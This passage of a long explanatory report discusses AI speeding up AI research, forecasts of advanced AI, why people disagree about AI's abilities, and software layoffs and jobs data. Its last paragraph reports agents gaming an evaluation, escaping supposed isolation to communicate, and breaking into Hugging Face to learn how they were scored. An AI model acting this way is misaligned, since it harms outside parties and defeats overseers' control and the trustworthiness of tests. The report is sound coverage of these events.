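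Cotra considers the tenfold figure very uncertain. It fits informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their speed-up at about twelvefold, but such reports are poor evidence. In a March survey, 130 Anthropic employees gave a median estimate of fourfold, which the company thought was somewhat too high. METR (2026) gave an earlier Anthropic staff survey little weight because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people struggle to answer such questions accurately. The developers in METR's first trial were wrong about the direction of the effect.

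### Whether something else caused the acceleration

One rival explanation is that Anthropic is late to a change that OpenAI went through in 2024. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues this in a comment on METR's report, posted in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). On the public Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models produced nearly all of that change. Anthropic's trend shows no such acceleration in 2024, but a similar one in late 2025.

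Each company has therefore sped up once, by about the same factor. If coding agents had doubled the pace again after reasoning models did, the leading models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, but nostalgebraist sees no sign of this. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 speedup, because they weren't good enough then. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and named reasoning models as the cause.

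METR partly agrees. It thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but claims that AI is now the main reason for the faster pace. Anthropic redacted METR's grounds for this claim, and the public data fit either account. A useful test would be whether OpenAI's models also begin to improve faster than they have since 2024. OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily too, so a feedback loop should eventually appear there as a second break in the trend, whereas nostalgebraist's account gives no reason to expect one.

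The Mythos models, a new and larger line from Anthropic, may instead have brought a single jump in ability. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum user dprkay redrew METR's graph several ways and found that it fits quite well with such a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. That acceleration is smaller than METR's figure but would still be substantial.

### When the loop feeds itself

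Whether faster research leads to still faster research depends on two opposing effects. Each new generation of models helps researchers work faster, but each further improvement is harder to find. If each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast but the next one takes 1.25 times as much work, each generation takes five sixths as long as the last. Starting from six months, the next would take five months, then a little over four, and an endless series of generations would fit into three years. If the two numbers were swapped, the generations would take 6, 7.2 and 8.6 months, so progress would slow even though researchers worked faster.

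Limits on chips or data would stop the first series long before it became endless. In July, METR published a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on an economic model of whether the feedback could sustain itself. In its assessment at Anthropic, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers can see only the conclusion.

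Cotra calculates that extending the current acceleration would lead to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year, but calls this extrapolation naive. The writer Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude leads, and projected that Claude would lead most of it by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The share Claude leads rose very quickly in 2026, but the remaining work probably includes more of the planning and judgement that are hardest for agents.

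### Forecasts of 2027 and 2050

Forecasts by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, rely heavily on this loop. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, every author thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 between 35% and 65%. Their main new evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

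The Forecasting Research Institute got much later dates from a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). For its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it asked them when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens by 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

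Part of the gap exists because the questions differ. To replace AI researchers, AI must master one occupation, where much of the work is code. The panel's milestone is reached only when AI has overtaken professionals in every occupation, including the one that takes longest. If AI had a 95% chance of overtaking professionals in each of 50 occupations by some date, and those chances were independent, the chance that it had overtaken them in all 50 would be only 8%.

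The chances are probably not independent, though, and people disagree partly about how closely they are linked. If automated researchers could quickly work out how to train models for law, therapy and management, most occupations would be automated at about the same time. But the last occupations could be automated decades after AI research if each one needs its own data, expert graders and years of results. METR's measurements at Anthropic can't show which of these will happen, because they mostly cover well-specified tasks.

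Differences in wording don't explain the whole gap between the forecasts. Outperforming top experts at virtually all tasks is about as demanding as the panel's milestone, and the AI Futures forecasters give it roughly even odds within about a year. They must expect the loop to overcome limits on compute and judgement quickly. A forecaster who expects those limits to hold could accept METR's estimate of a doubling and still give a date in the 2040s. Naam disputes the short forecasts, arguing that the tasks agents reliably finish inside OpenAI and Google are far too short to suggest that superintelligence is close.

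The panel also answered in April and May, before METR had its findings from Anthropic. Even close observers had expected a smaller speed-up. Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Some of the panel's experts would presumably give earlier dates now. But those who chose 2050 because they expect a few occupations to remain unautomated for decades have much less reason to change their answer when Anthropic's benchmark scores rise faster.

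## Why people disagree about what AI can do

Forecasters can look at the same benchmark results and disagree by decades about the future of AI. Most people have never seen those results and judge AI by what it has done for them. Because AI has improved unevenly, two people can describe their own experience accurately and still reach opposite conclusions.

### How the same technology leaves different impressions

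People disagree partly because the products they use run on different models. In April 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode still ran on a GPT-4o-era model with a self-reported knowledge cutoff of April 2024. Willison (2026) observed that people expect the AI that talks to them to be the smartest one available, so few would guess they were using such an old model.

People's views of AI also depend on when they last tried it. By METR's recent estimates, the best models' time horizon on software tasks grows about seven- to tenfold in a year, so a programmer who gave up on agents a year ago remembers a much weaker system. Where AI has improved more slowly, such as in giving personal advice, an old impression may still be roughly right.

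Even a large improvement can go unnoticed on easy tasks. Take an older model with a two-hour time horizon, close to GPT-5's in August 2025, and a newer one with a 40-hour horizon, like GPT-6 Astra's a year later. METR's curve, with its usual slope of 0.6, predicts these success rates:

| Length of task for a person | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% | 99.5% |
| 1 hour | 65% | 96% |
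| 8 hours | 23% | 80% |

Someone who gives the older model ten five-minute tasks will probably see it complete all ten, in which case the newer model can't look better. Someone who gives each model ten eight-hour tasks will see the older one complete about two and the newer one about eight. The curve describes software tasks, so these numbers are only illustrative for office work.

People also infer too much from AI's failures on easy tasks. *Human Learning about AI*, a 2024 paper, reports laboratory experiments in which people assumed that the tasks humans find hard or easy are also hard or easy for AI. That assumption is sensible when judging a colleague. Suppose a new assistant, human or AI, is equally likely to be good or bad, and gets a very simple question wrong. If good human assistants make such mistakes 1% of the time and bad ones 30%, the chance that a human assistant is good drops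 to 3%. But if good AI models make them 10% of the time and bad ones still 30%, the chance that an AI assistant is good should drop only to 25%. Anyone who judges the AI by the human error rates will dismiss it too quickly.

The same paper describes a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. Some of its unhelpful answers looked less like what a person would have said than others. The less human-like ones were no more informative about the AI's quality, but they significantly reduced users' trust and later use.

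This habit could also make people overrate AI. A person who could rewrite a large program in an hour would surely be a good judge of whether it needed rewriting. A programmer who watches an agent do this may therefore trust the agent's judgement too, although METR and Epoch AI have found that models are much weaker at such judgements.

### An office worker and a programmer

Suppose that in April 2026, an office worker and a programmer both use OpenAI's products. The office worker has the free version of ChatGPT. She asks its voice mode whether to walk or drive to a car wash around the corner, and it tells her to walk, even though she needs to bring the car. At work, she has ChatGPT rewrite a few emails, and the results are fluent but stiff. A year earlier, it invented a figure for one of her reports, and she hasn't trusted it with anything difficult since.

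The programmer pays $200 a month for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The programmer has set aside two weeks to reorganise a program that has grown messy over several years, and gives the job to Codex. It works alone for an hour, and when it finishes, all the tests pass.

The office worker concludes that AI can't be trusted with simple things, and the programmer concludes that it will soon do most work on a computer. If they swapped products but kept asking for the same things, neither would learn much. Codex would probably answer the car wash question correctly, but it would improve the office worker's emails only a little, and voice mode can't reorganise the programmer's files.

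The office worker and the programmer would disagree less if they asked AI for different things. The office worker might have Codex combine thirty spreadsheets, a job that usually takes her two days, and then check the totals. The programmer might ask it whether customers want the program. Codex would answer that fluently too, but the programmer couldn't run a test to check the answer.

### Karpathy's two groups

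The car wash and hour-long rewrite examples come from a post that Andrej Karpathy wrote on X on 9 April 2026, which Thread Reader reproduces in full. He was replying to a user called staysaasy, who had written that people's awe at AI is perfectly correlated with how much they use it to code.

Karpathy describes two groups who talk past each other. The first is made up of the many people who tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point in the previous year and let it shape their views too much. They laugh at its mistakes, which are real. The second group pays for the best agents and uses them professionally for programming, mathematics or research. Karpathy jokes that these people are the most prone to "AI psychosis", but the staggering progress they have seen is also real.

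Many people belong to neither group, because they pay for the newest models but use them for searching, writing and advice. Karpathy thinks they miss most of the progress too, since companies have improved the models less at these tasks, partly because the results are harder to check and partly because the tasks bring in less money. If he is right, a better subscription won't do much to change sceptics' minds unless they also use it for different tasks.

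OpenClaw, an AI agent, became popular early in 2026. Karpathy also passes on a suggestion that it may have drawn so much attention because it gave many non-technical people their first experience of the latest agents.

The post draws on what Karpathy saw in his own feed, and his use of AI is extreme. Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) reports that he spends 16 hours a day giving commands to groups of agents. The article adds a third group, the resisters, who understand AI, believe they know where it is heading and want nothing to do with it. They disagree with the enthusiasts about whether the technology is welcome, and a better demonstration of what AI can do might only worry them more.

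Programmers who use the same agents on the same code also disagree. In June, Willison (2026) discussed a split inside software teams between enthusiasts, who see how quickly they can now produce code, and sceptics, who see systems that nobody fully understands. Sceptics point out that the damage appears later, when something breaks and an on-call engineer has to repair unfamiliar code. A programmer who writes new features and one who answers alarms at night could form very different views of the same agent, and their normal work doesn't lead them to compare experiences.

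### Shumer's essay and the replies

Two months before Karpathy's post, the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer made a bolder argument in *Something Big Is Happening*, an essay he posted on X on 10 February. By 12 February, X showed 73 million views, though its counts aren't always reliable, according to QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026). Fortune republished the essay as *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026).

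Shumer compares the moment to February 2020, when a few people were worrying about a distant virus and most others thought they were overreacting. He writes that he now describes in plain English what he wants built, leaves the computer for hours and comes back to finished work better than he could have done himself. He argues that most people still judge AI by the versions they tried in 2023 and 2024, and that programmers are the first to go through something that will reach other professions later. As evidence of the pace, he cites METR's time horizons and the role of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex in its own creation.

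Karpathy and Shumer agree about what programmers have seen, but Shumer expects other work to follow coding after a delay. If he is right, an accountant can learn what is coming by watching programmers, but doing so could be misleading if AI's abilities stay uneven because some work is much harder to check or for AI to learn from.

Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, accept that AI can do complex, time-consuming tasks at record speed, but call Shumer's other conclusions irresponsible. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, objects that Shumer's evidence is almost entirely personal and that his comparison with COVID fails. A virus spreads regardless of what institutions do, while a new technology has to get through markets, regulation, purchasing departments and questions of legal liability.

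Pavón's point about institutions is more about when AI will change other professions than about what it can do. A model might draft reliable contracts years before law firms let it send them to clients without a lawyer's review. Shumer could therefore be right about AI's abilities but wrong to expect changes as sudden as those of March 2020.

The more damaging objection is that programmers are generalising from an unusual kind of work. Shumer can leave an agent alone for hours because tests will show him and the agent whether the program works. A lawyer who does the same with a contract may come back to something that looks just as finished, but a badly worded clause might not cause trouble for three years.

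People who work closely with AI take this objection seriously. Fortune (2026) reports that Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, wrote in July that AI had not yet had a significant impact on the US labour market, which he attributed to its "stubbornly jagged" abilities. He is very unlikely to have formed that view from using an old free chatbot. Robert Wiblin considers the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting advanced AI. Some of the best attempts to measure this gap are odd experiments, such as a real café where an AI manager deals with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

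Events at Anthropic partly support Shumer. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) reports that non-technical employees there used AI for coding about twice a month each in August 2025 and 90 times a month by May 2026. One salesperson spent three or four hours building a dashboard that would previously have taken engineers several days. So within a year, people outside programming did go through something like what programmers had, but they did so by taking up programming. The salesperson's dashboard doesn't show that AI has become as good at persuading customers as it is at writing code.

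### How often people use AI

Surveys suggest that fewer people now fit Karpathy's description of someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of US adults polled in May 2026 had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Weekly users have recent experience with AI, though many of them may be using old or free models.

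Intensive use at work is much rarer. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that in the third quarter, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. That leaves 37% who used it occasionally and 47% who used it less than that or never.

AI use also varies a lot by industry. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, compared with more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. The Census figures cover businesses and Gallup's cover employees, so they can't be compared directly. Both are consistent with the idea that people in a few industries have far more experience with AI than everyone else, but neither separates people who run coding agents from people who use AI to edit emails.

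Businesses seem to have become better at predicting their own use of AI. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a paper based on the same Census survey, compares what firms predicted between 2023 and 2026 with what they did. At first, adoption was slower than they expected, then it was briefly faster, and recently it has been close to their predictions. Firms can check predictions about their own use fairly soon, without the years of waiting needed to check a belief about AI in 2030.

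US adults' feelings about AI have barely changed. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned. A year earlier, the figures were 50% and 10%. Coding agents improved a lot over that year, so either most people didn't notice or the improvement didn't make them feel better about AI.

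People's concern about AI is a poor guide to how capable they think it is. In October, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported on a survey of more than 7,300 adults. Their overall sentiment scored 42 out of 100, which is negative, but they expected AI to make the economy grow. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes AI as both underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory. One person can hold both views and count as a sceptic or an alarmist, depending on the question.

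### What Anthropic's staff and the public expect

The best evidence on whether the public underrates AI comes from surveys that Anthropic ran in August 2026. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of 10,980 US adults with those of 1,334 Anthropic employees, who answered mostly the same questions. According to Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a detailed summary in Korean, people saw eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level discovery. For each task, they estimated when AI could do it as well as a skilled expert, whether or not any company would use it.

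Staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about the future. 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. On average, staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by then, while US workers expected it to be able to do 28% of theirs.

People who agree about what AI can do today can easily make very different forecasts. Suppose two people both think that AI can now handle one-hour tasks, but one expects that length to double every four months and the other every two years. The first would predict that in four years AI will handle tasks about 4,000 hours long, while the second would predict four hours. Someone who has watched coding agents improve month by month has a reason to expect fast growth that an occasional user lacks, even if both would describe today's models in the same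 way.

This result counts against the simple claim that the public doesn't realise what AI can already do. In some areas, people may even overrate it. Oracore.dev's *Anthropic's survey turns AI anxiety into policy* reports that in an earlier Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, 75% rated AI as good as humans or better at research. In Epoch AI's tests a year later, no model met the standard for its staff's research tasks. Many respondents probably took "research" to mean looking things up, which models do well.

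Some evidence supports a weaker version of the claim. Sacher and colleagues also asked people who use AI at work how much time it saves. Of these users, 59% of staff and 26% of the public said a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI. People who agree that AI writes code as well as an expert can still have very different ideas of how much it changes a working day. The time savings are people's own estimates, so they may be quite inaccurate.

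Anthropic's sampling also limits what the comparison can show. The polling firm Morning Consult recruited the public sample from people who had signed up for an online panel, so the sample left out adults who don't use the internet. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of the public answered "don't know", and the researchers excluded those answers. If they had counted those answers as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery, the share who expected one would have been between 31% and 34% instead of 39%. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September, the share was 44%.

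Anthropic's employees are even less typical. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply to work there, and those who are hired have a financial interest in its success. Some have probably used models that the public hasn't seen. According to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), by August interactive agents were working six hours at the company for every hour that employees worked. The staff survey also covered every department, so it doesn't compare programmers with everyone else.

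Sacher and colleagues think the two groups differ because of their experience with AI. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups therefore seem to agree on how automation affects the economy but disagree on how much automation to expect. This doesn't show whether working at Anthropic made people expect more from AI or whether they joined because they already did.

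### Whether using agents changes people's minds

Staysaasy's claim about coding and awe has the same problem. People who are already impressed by AI are more likely to try coding with it, so the two would be correlated even if using it changed nobody's mind.

The correlation is also far from perfect. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, users estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff, who test coding agents for a living, reported smaller gains than any other group it examined. METR suspects its staff had in mind earlier findings that people misjudge AI's effect on their work.

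How much AI does in someone's occupation has a small but measurable effect on how they see it. In another survey, Anthropic compared how threatened people felt in their jobs with how much of each job AI was already doing. For every additional ten percentage points of a job that AI did, the share of people who felt threatened rose by 1.3 points. That share would then be only 6.5 points higher in an occupation where AI does 60% of the tasks than in one where it does 10%.

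Long experience with agents doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs either. Lobentanzer (2026) reviewed controlled trials and other evidence, and found that people's expectations before deploying agents differed systematically from the results. In METR's 2025 trial, AI slowed developers down. They had predicted it would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they estimated a saving almost as large.

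That trial covered only speed, and its participants were already programmers. To test Karpathy's account, researchers could give a good coding agent to a random half of a few hundred office workers for a month, and ask everyone before and after what AI can do in programming, in their own job and in jobs they know little about. If he is right, the workers with the agent should raise their estimates mainly for programming and for the parts of their job that code can handle. If they raised their estimates just as much for nursing or management, where they had seen no new evidence, that would support the critics who think programmers generalise too readily from code.

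## How the example of software shapes views on jobs, markets and policy

Employers, investors and politicians, like programmers, draw general conclusions about AI from coding, though few of them have watched an agent track down a bug. They learn about software from layoff announcements, share prices and security incidents, all of which have causes besides what AI can do.

### Layoffs at Block, Snap and Intuit

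In late February 2026, Block, the company behind the payment services Square and Cash App, announced that it would lay off more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 employees. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that AI tools had changed what it means to build and run a company (Kurtenbach, 2026). He also predicted that most companies would make similar cuts within a year, according to Angelo's *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff* (2026).

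Block had other reasons to cut staff. Three weeks earlier, Mascarenhas and Mason (2026), in *Dorsey’s Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push*, reported that the company was already warning hundreds of employees that they might lose their jobs. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, point out that Block had more than tripled its headcount during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. They also quote a data scientist who left Cash App after seeing "very limited gains in productivity" from AI. Dorsey admitted to over-hiring during the pandemic but said that Block had corrected this in mid-2024, according to DL News' *Jack Dorsey’s Block slashes 40% of staff in major AI-driven restructuring*.

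Block's finance chief also denied that the cuts were about bloat, Fortune (2026) reports. Gross profit per employee was about $1 million in 2025 and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if the company met its targets. That wouldn't necessarily mean employees had become twice as productive, because cutting 40% of the staff would raise the figure to about $1.67 million even if gross profit didn't grow. Reaching the target would then require only 20% growth in gross profit, which could come from many things other than AI.

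Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, cut about 1,000 jobs in April, including 16% of its full-time staff. In *Organizational Changes at Snap*, chief executive Evan Spiegel (2026) told employees that the changes would save more than $500 million a year and help the company become profitable. He also said that AI was reducing repetitive work and helping teams move faster. Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as the memo's main reason for the cuts, but Spiegel puts costs and profitability first.

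The Next Web's *Snap cuts 1,000 jobs as Spiegel bets AI can do the work* (2026) reports that an investor, Irenic Capital Management, had publicly recommended eliminating about 1,000 roles before Snap made the cuts. Narayanan and Kapoor add that 150 of the lost jobs were in the augmented reality division and covered many kinds of work. If AI had caused the cuts, one would expect them to fall on programmers throughout the company.

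Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, cut about 3,000 jobs in May, or 17% of its workforce, and announced deals with Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the press connected the cuts to the deals, although Intuit's chief executive said that none of the cuts had to do with AI. Christopher reported in *Intuit* (2026) that the finance chief also denied that AI was replacing employees, and that the company blamed "too many organizational layers".

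Intuit did want to invest more in AI, however, so spending on AI may have contributed to the cuts without AI taking over anyone's work. Amazon's finance chief similarly attributed 16,000 layoffs in January to cost reductions as the company spent more on AI.

### AI as the stated reason

Narayanan and Kapoor found the same mismatch in every story of AI-driven software layoffs they examined. They also cite a survey in which 59% of US hiring managers admitted they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it is better received than financial trouble.

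Some executives seem to believe the explanation. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives worldwide, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use. People can therefore lose their jobs because of what employers expect from AI, whether or not those expectations turn out to be right.

Companies tell regulators something different. In March 2025, New York became the first US state to ask firms reporting mass layoffs whether automation was a cause. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year, and none said it was. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had done so. Its notice covered 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers who lost their jobs in the state over the period, or about 0.2%.

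That figure may be too low because firms could be under-reporting, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. A company that impresses investors by mentioning AI may not want to make the same claim in a government filing. What companies want readers to believe shapes both their announcements and their filings, so the true share of AI-driven layoffs could lie anywhere in the wide range between the two.

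Layoffs may also be the wrong measure of AI's effect on jobs. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review of the evidence by Stanford economists, reports that human resources executives see more effect in merged roles and in vacancies that companies decide not to fill. Companies do not have to announce a decision not to hire.

### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor also treat software as a test case for other office work, but they reach the opposite conclusion from Dorsey. AI is further along in software than in any other profession, and few regulations slow its use there. They argue that if AI hasn't caused mass layoffs even in software, most other professions are likely to be better protected.

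They divide the work into three layers, which they compare to a sandwich: deciding, executing and delivering. For the calendar bug, deciding includes settling what should happen to a weekly meeting when its participants live in countries that change their clocks on different dates. Executing means designing and writing the fix. Delivering means testing, releasing and maintaining it, and answering to customers if their meetings move. AI compresses the executing layer, but people still need a deep understanding of the program and the business to decide and deliver.

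Writing code is only part of a developer's job. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 paper in which earlier estimates of the share of time developers spend coding ranged from 9% to 61%. They also cite a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. One would expect this gap if people remained the bottleneck, though part of it may have other causes, since some of the extra lines may be padding and each release may contain more than before.

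Narayanan and Kapoor don't think better models will remove the outer layers. Once AI can make a decision reliably, every company can use it for that decision, so people compete by making harder decisions. Laws and professional norms can also keep a human accountable for the result.

This argument persuasively explains why some people will still be needed, but it doesn't show how many. A company with ten engineers might move them all to harder decisions, or it might need only two for those decisions and not replace the other eight as they leave. The boundary between the layers isn't fixed either. METR saw models get noticeably better at designing evaluations within a year, even though that task consists largely of deciding what is worth measuring.

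The number of jobs also depends on how much more software people buy when it gets cheaper. Suppose each worker produces A times as much as before and prices fall in proportion. Then employment changes by this factor:

L = A^(ε − 1)

Here ε is the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If workers become twice as productive, employment grows by 41% when the elasticity is 1.5 and falls by 29% when it is 0.5.

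Narayanan and Kapoor think demand for software is highly elastic, because nearly all office work can use more of it, and they expect demand for software engineers to stay steady or even grow. This argument weakens their claim that other professions are better protected, because demand in some of them is less elastic. Households don't file more tax returns when accountants charge less, for example. Licensing and liability rules may slow the use of AI in accounting, but once firms adopt it, accountants could lose more work than programmers did.

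The three-layer picture has nevertheless spread beyond software. In a talk at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan drew it as a hamburger whose patty shrinks while its buns grow. In July, Fortune (2026) applied the drawing to work in general, after the product chief of Yahoo Finance immediately recognised the pattern. A manager recognising the pattern is a reason to examine other occupations in the same way, but the measurements behind the picture still come from programming.

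### The hiring of young workers

The most widely discussed evidence of harm to workers comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow 3.5 to 5 million US employees each month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or help with.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

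Software developers are in the group of occupations most exposed to AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which tracks the same payroll data month by month, shows that employment has fallen sharply for developers aged 22 to 25, fallen modestly for those slightly older, and grown for the rest. Across exposed occupations, the gap between younger and older workers comes mainly from companies hiring fewer young people. Young workers who already have such jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them since 2022.

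The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a 13% decline. That figure is not directly comparable with the 19% because it came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm. By the simpler measure now used, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by four points.

The gap persists when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations. This is the most useful result for anyone generalising from software, because direct evidence about other occupations is worth more than an analogy with programming. Employment of young customer service representatives has fallen much as it has for young developers, but employment of young home health aides, whose work is mostly physical and personal, has grown. Declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment has held steady or risen where they mainly use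 it to assist their own work.

Critics doubt that AI caused the decline, at least in its early stage. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and SIEPR cites two papers that found hiring in exposed occupations started to fall after that but before ChatGPT's release. Remote work may also have made beginners less attractive to employers, because they learn less from colleagues they rarely meet. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls for such factors, the decline among young workers became notable only in 2024. By then models were more capable and more companies used them, so an effect of AI is more plausible for the later years than for 2022.

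In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied that interest rates are a poor explanation for why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked.

Education is a harder problem for the study. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation shrinks the difference to nine points, which is only marginally significant. Demand for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also be best at the book knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. The payroll data can't distinguish between these explanations. The gap is also larger at the firms in the payroll data than in national surveys,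 and the researchers describe it without claiming that AI caused it.

### Developer employment in 2026

*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a study by two Federal Reserve Board economists, covers programmers of all ages. It uses a national household survey to track occupations in which programming is an important skill. These occupations make up about 3.7% of US employment. The number of coders grew by nearly 5% a year before ChatGPT's release and by about 1% a year afterwards.

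Some of this slowdown could have come from trouble in the industries that employ coders. Crane and Soto therefore calculated how many coders there would be if every industry had kept the same proportion of them. If banks had cut 5% of their staff, for instance, they would be expected to employ 5% fewer coders even without AI. After this adjustment, coder employment still grew about three percentage points a year more slowly than before. Over three years, that is roughly 9% fewer coding jobs than expected, even though the total kept growing. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the method can't capture self-employment, so some of the missing coders may have started businesses.

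The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2026) points out in *The data does not show mass unemployment* that the United States had more software developers per head in 2025 than in 2021, with slightly higher average pay. This is good evidence against a collapse through 2025. But the total can rise even when the job market for beginners is bad, and the figures end before agents became able to do day-long tasks.

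Job postings respond faster than employment totals. In late February 2026, US postings for software developers were still 29% below their pre-pandemic level, according to *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, a series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database. Postings had begun to recover, but mostly for senior roles, which made up 71% of the net increase between May 2025 and May 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Roles with AI in the title made up 37%, with some jobs counted in both groups. In Britain, developer postings rose by 14% while total vacancies fell by about 10% from their level in January 2025, Fortune (2026) reported in August.

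The recovery may already have slowed. In November, *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reported that demand for engineers had stalled and that job growth at technology companies was mostly outside software.

Associated Press' *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026) reported in September that new graduates still face a difficult market, especially in software development. SIEPR puts unemployment among recent graduates in all subjects at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. Among workers of all ages, however, unemployment has risen by 0.77 points since 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, slightly less than the 0.85-point rise in the least exposed ones. So far, the software profession seems to have become harder to enter, but there is little sign that AI is pushing out the people already in it.

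### What share prices reveal

Investors can react to AI progress before it shows up in employment figures. Early in 2026, shares in software companies fell after AI developers released new tools. If agents make programs cheap to write, customers might build their own instead of paying for subscriptions, and new competitors could quickly copy established products.

Narayanan and Kapoor's three layers suggest a limit to this threat. A shop that had an agent write its payroll software would still have to decide what the software should do, keep up with changes in tax law, and answer to employees who were paid the wrong amount. Many customers pay for a subscription more to avoid those jobs than to get the code. Share prices also depend on what investors expect, so they can fall before any customer has left.

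Investors were still nervous in May, when Intuit's shares fell 10% in after-hours trading on the day it announced its job cuts. The fall came amid lingering fears of disruption by AI, according to Reuters' *Intuit misses quarterly revenue estimates, announces plans to cut 17% of workforce* (2026). Intuit also missed revenue estimates that day, so we can't attribute the whole fall to AI.

Investors had reacted well to the other layoffs. Block's shares rose more than 20% in premarket trading, and Snap's rose about 8%. Cheaper programming can reduce a software company's payroll and also hurt its sales, which may partly explain the different reactions. But investors often welcome lower costs whatever the reason, and they learned about AI's role at Block from Dorsey's own letter. The rise in Block's share price therefore doesn't independently confirm that AI could do the work of 4,000 people,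 though it gives other executives a reason to attribute their own cuts to AI.

### Security as the route to government

Governments have a more immediate reason to care about coding agents, because skill with code includes finding flaws in it. An agent that can trace late meetings in a calendar program to one faulty function could also find a mistake that lets strangers read the calendar. That discovery could help the owner repair the program or a criminal break in. This is why officials responded to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as a security matter.

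In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation was scored. Agents that tamper with tests during training have a similar aim, but this attack harmed another company.

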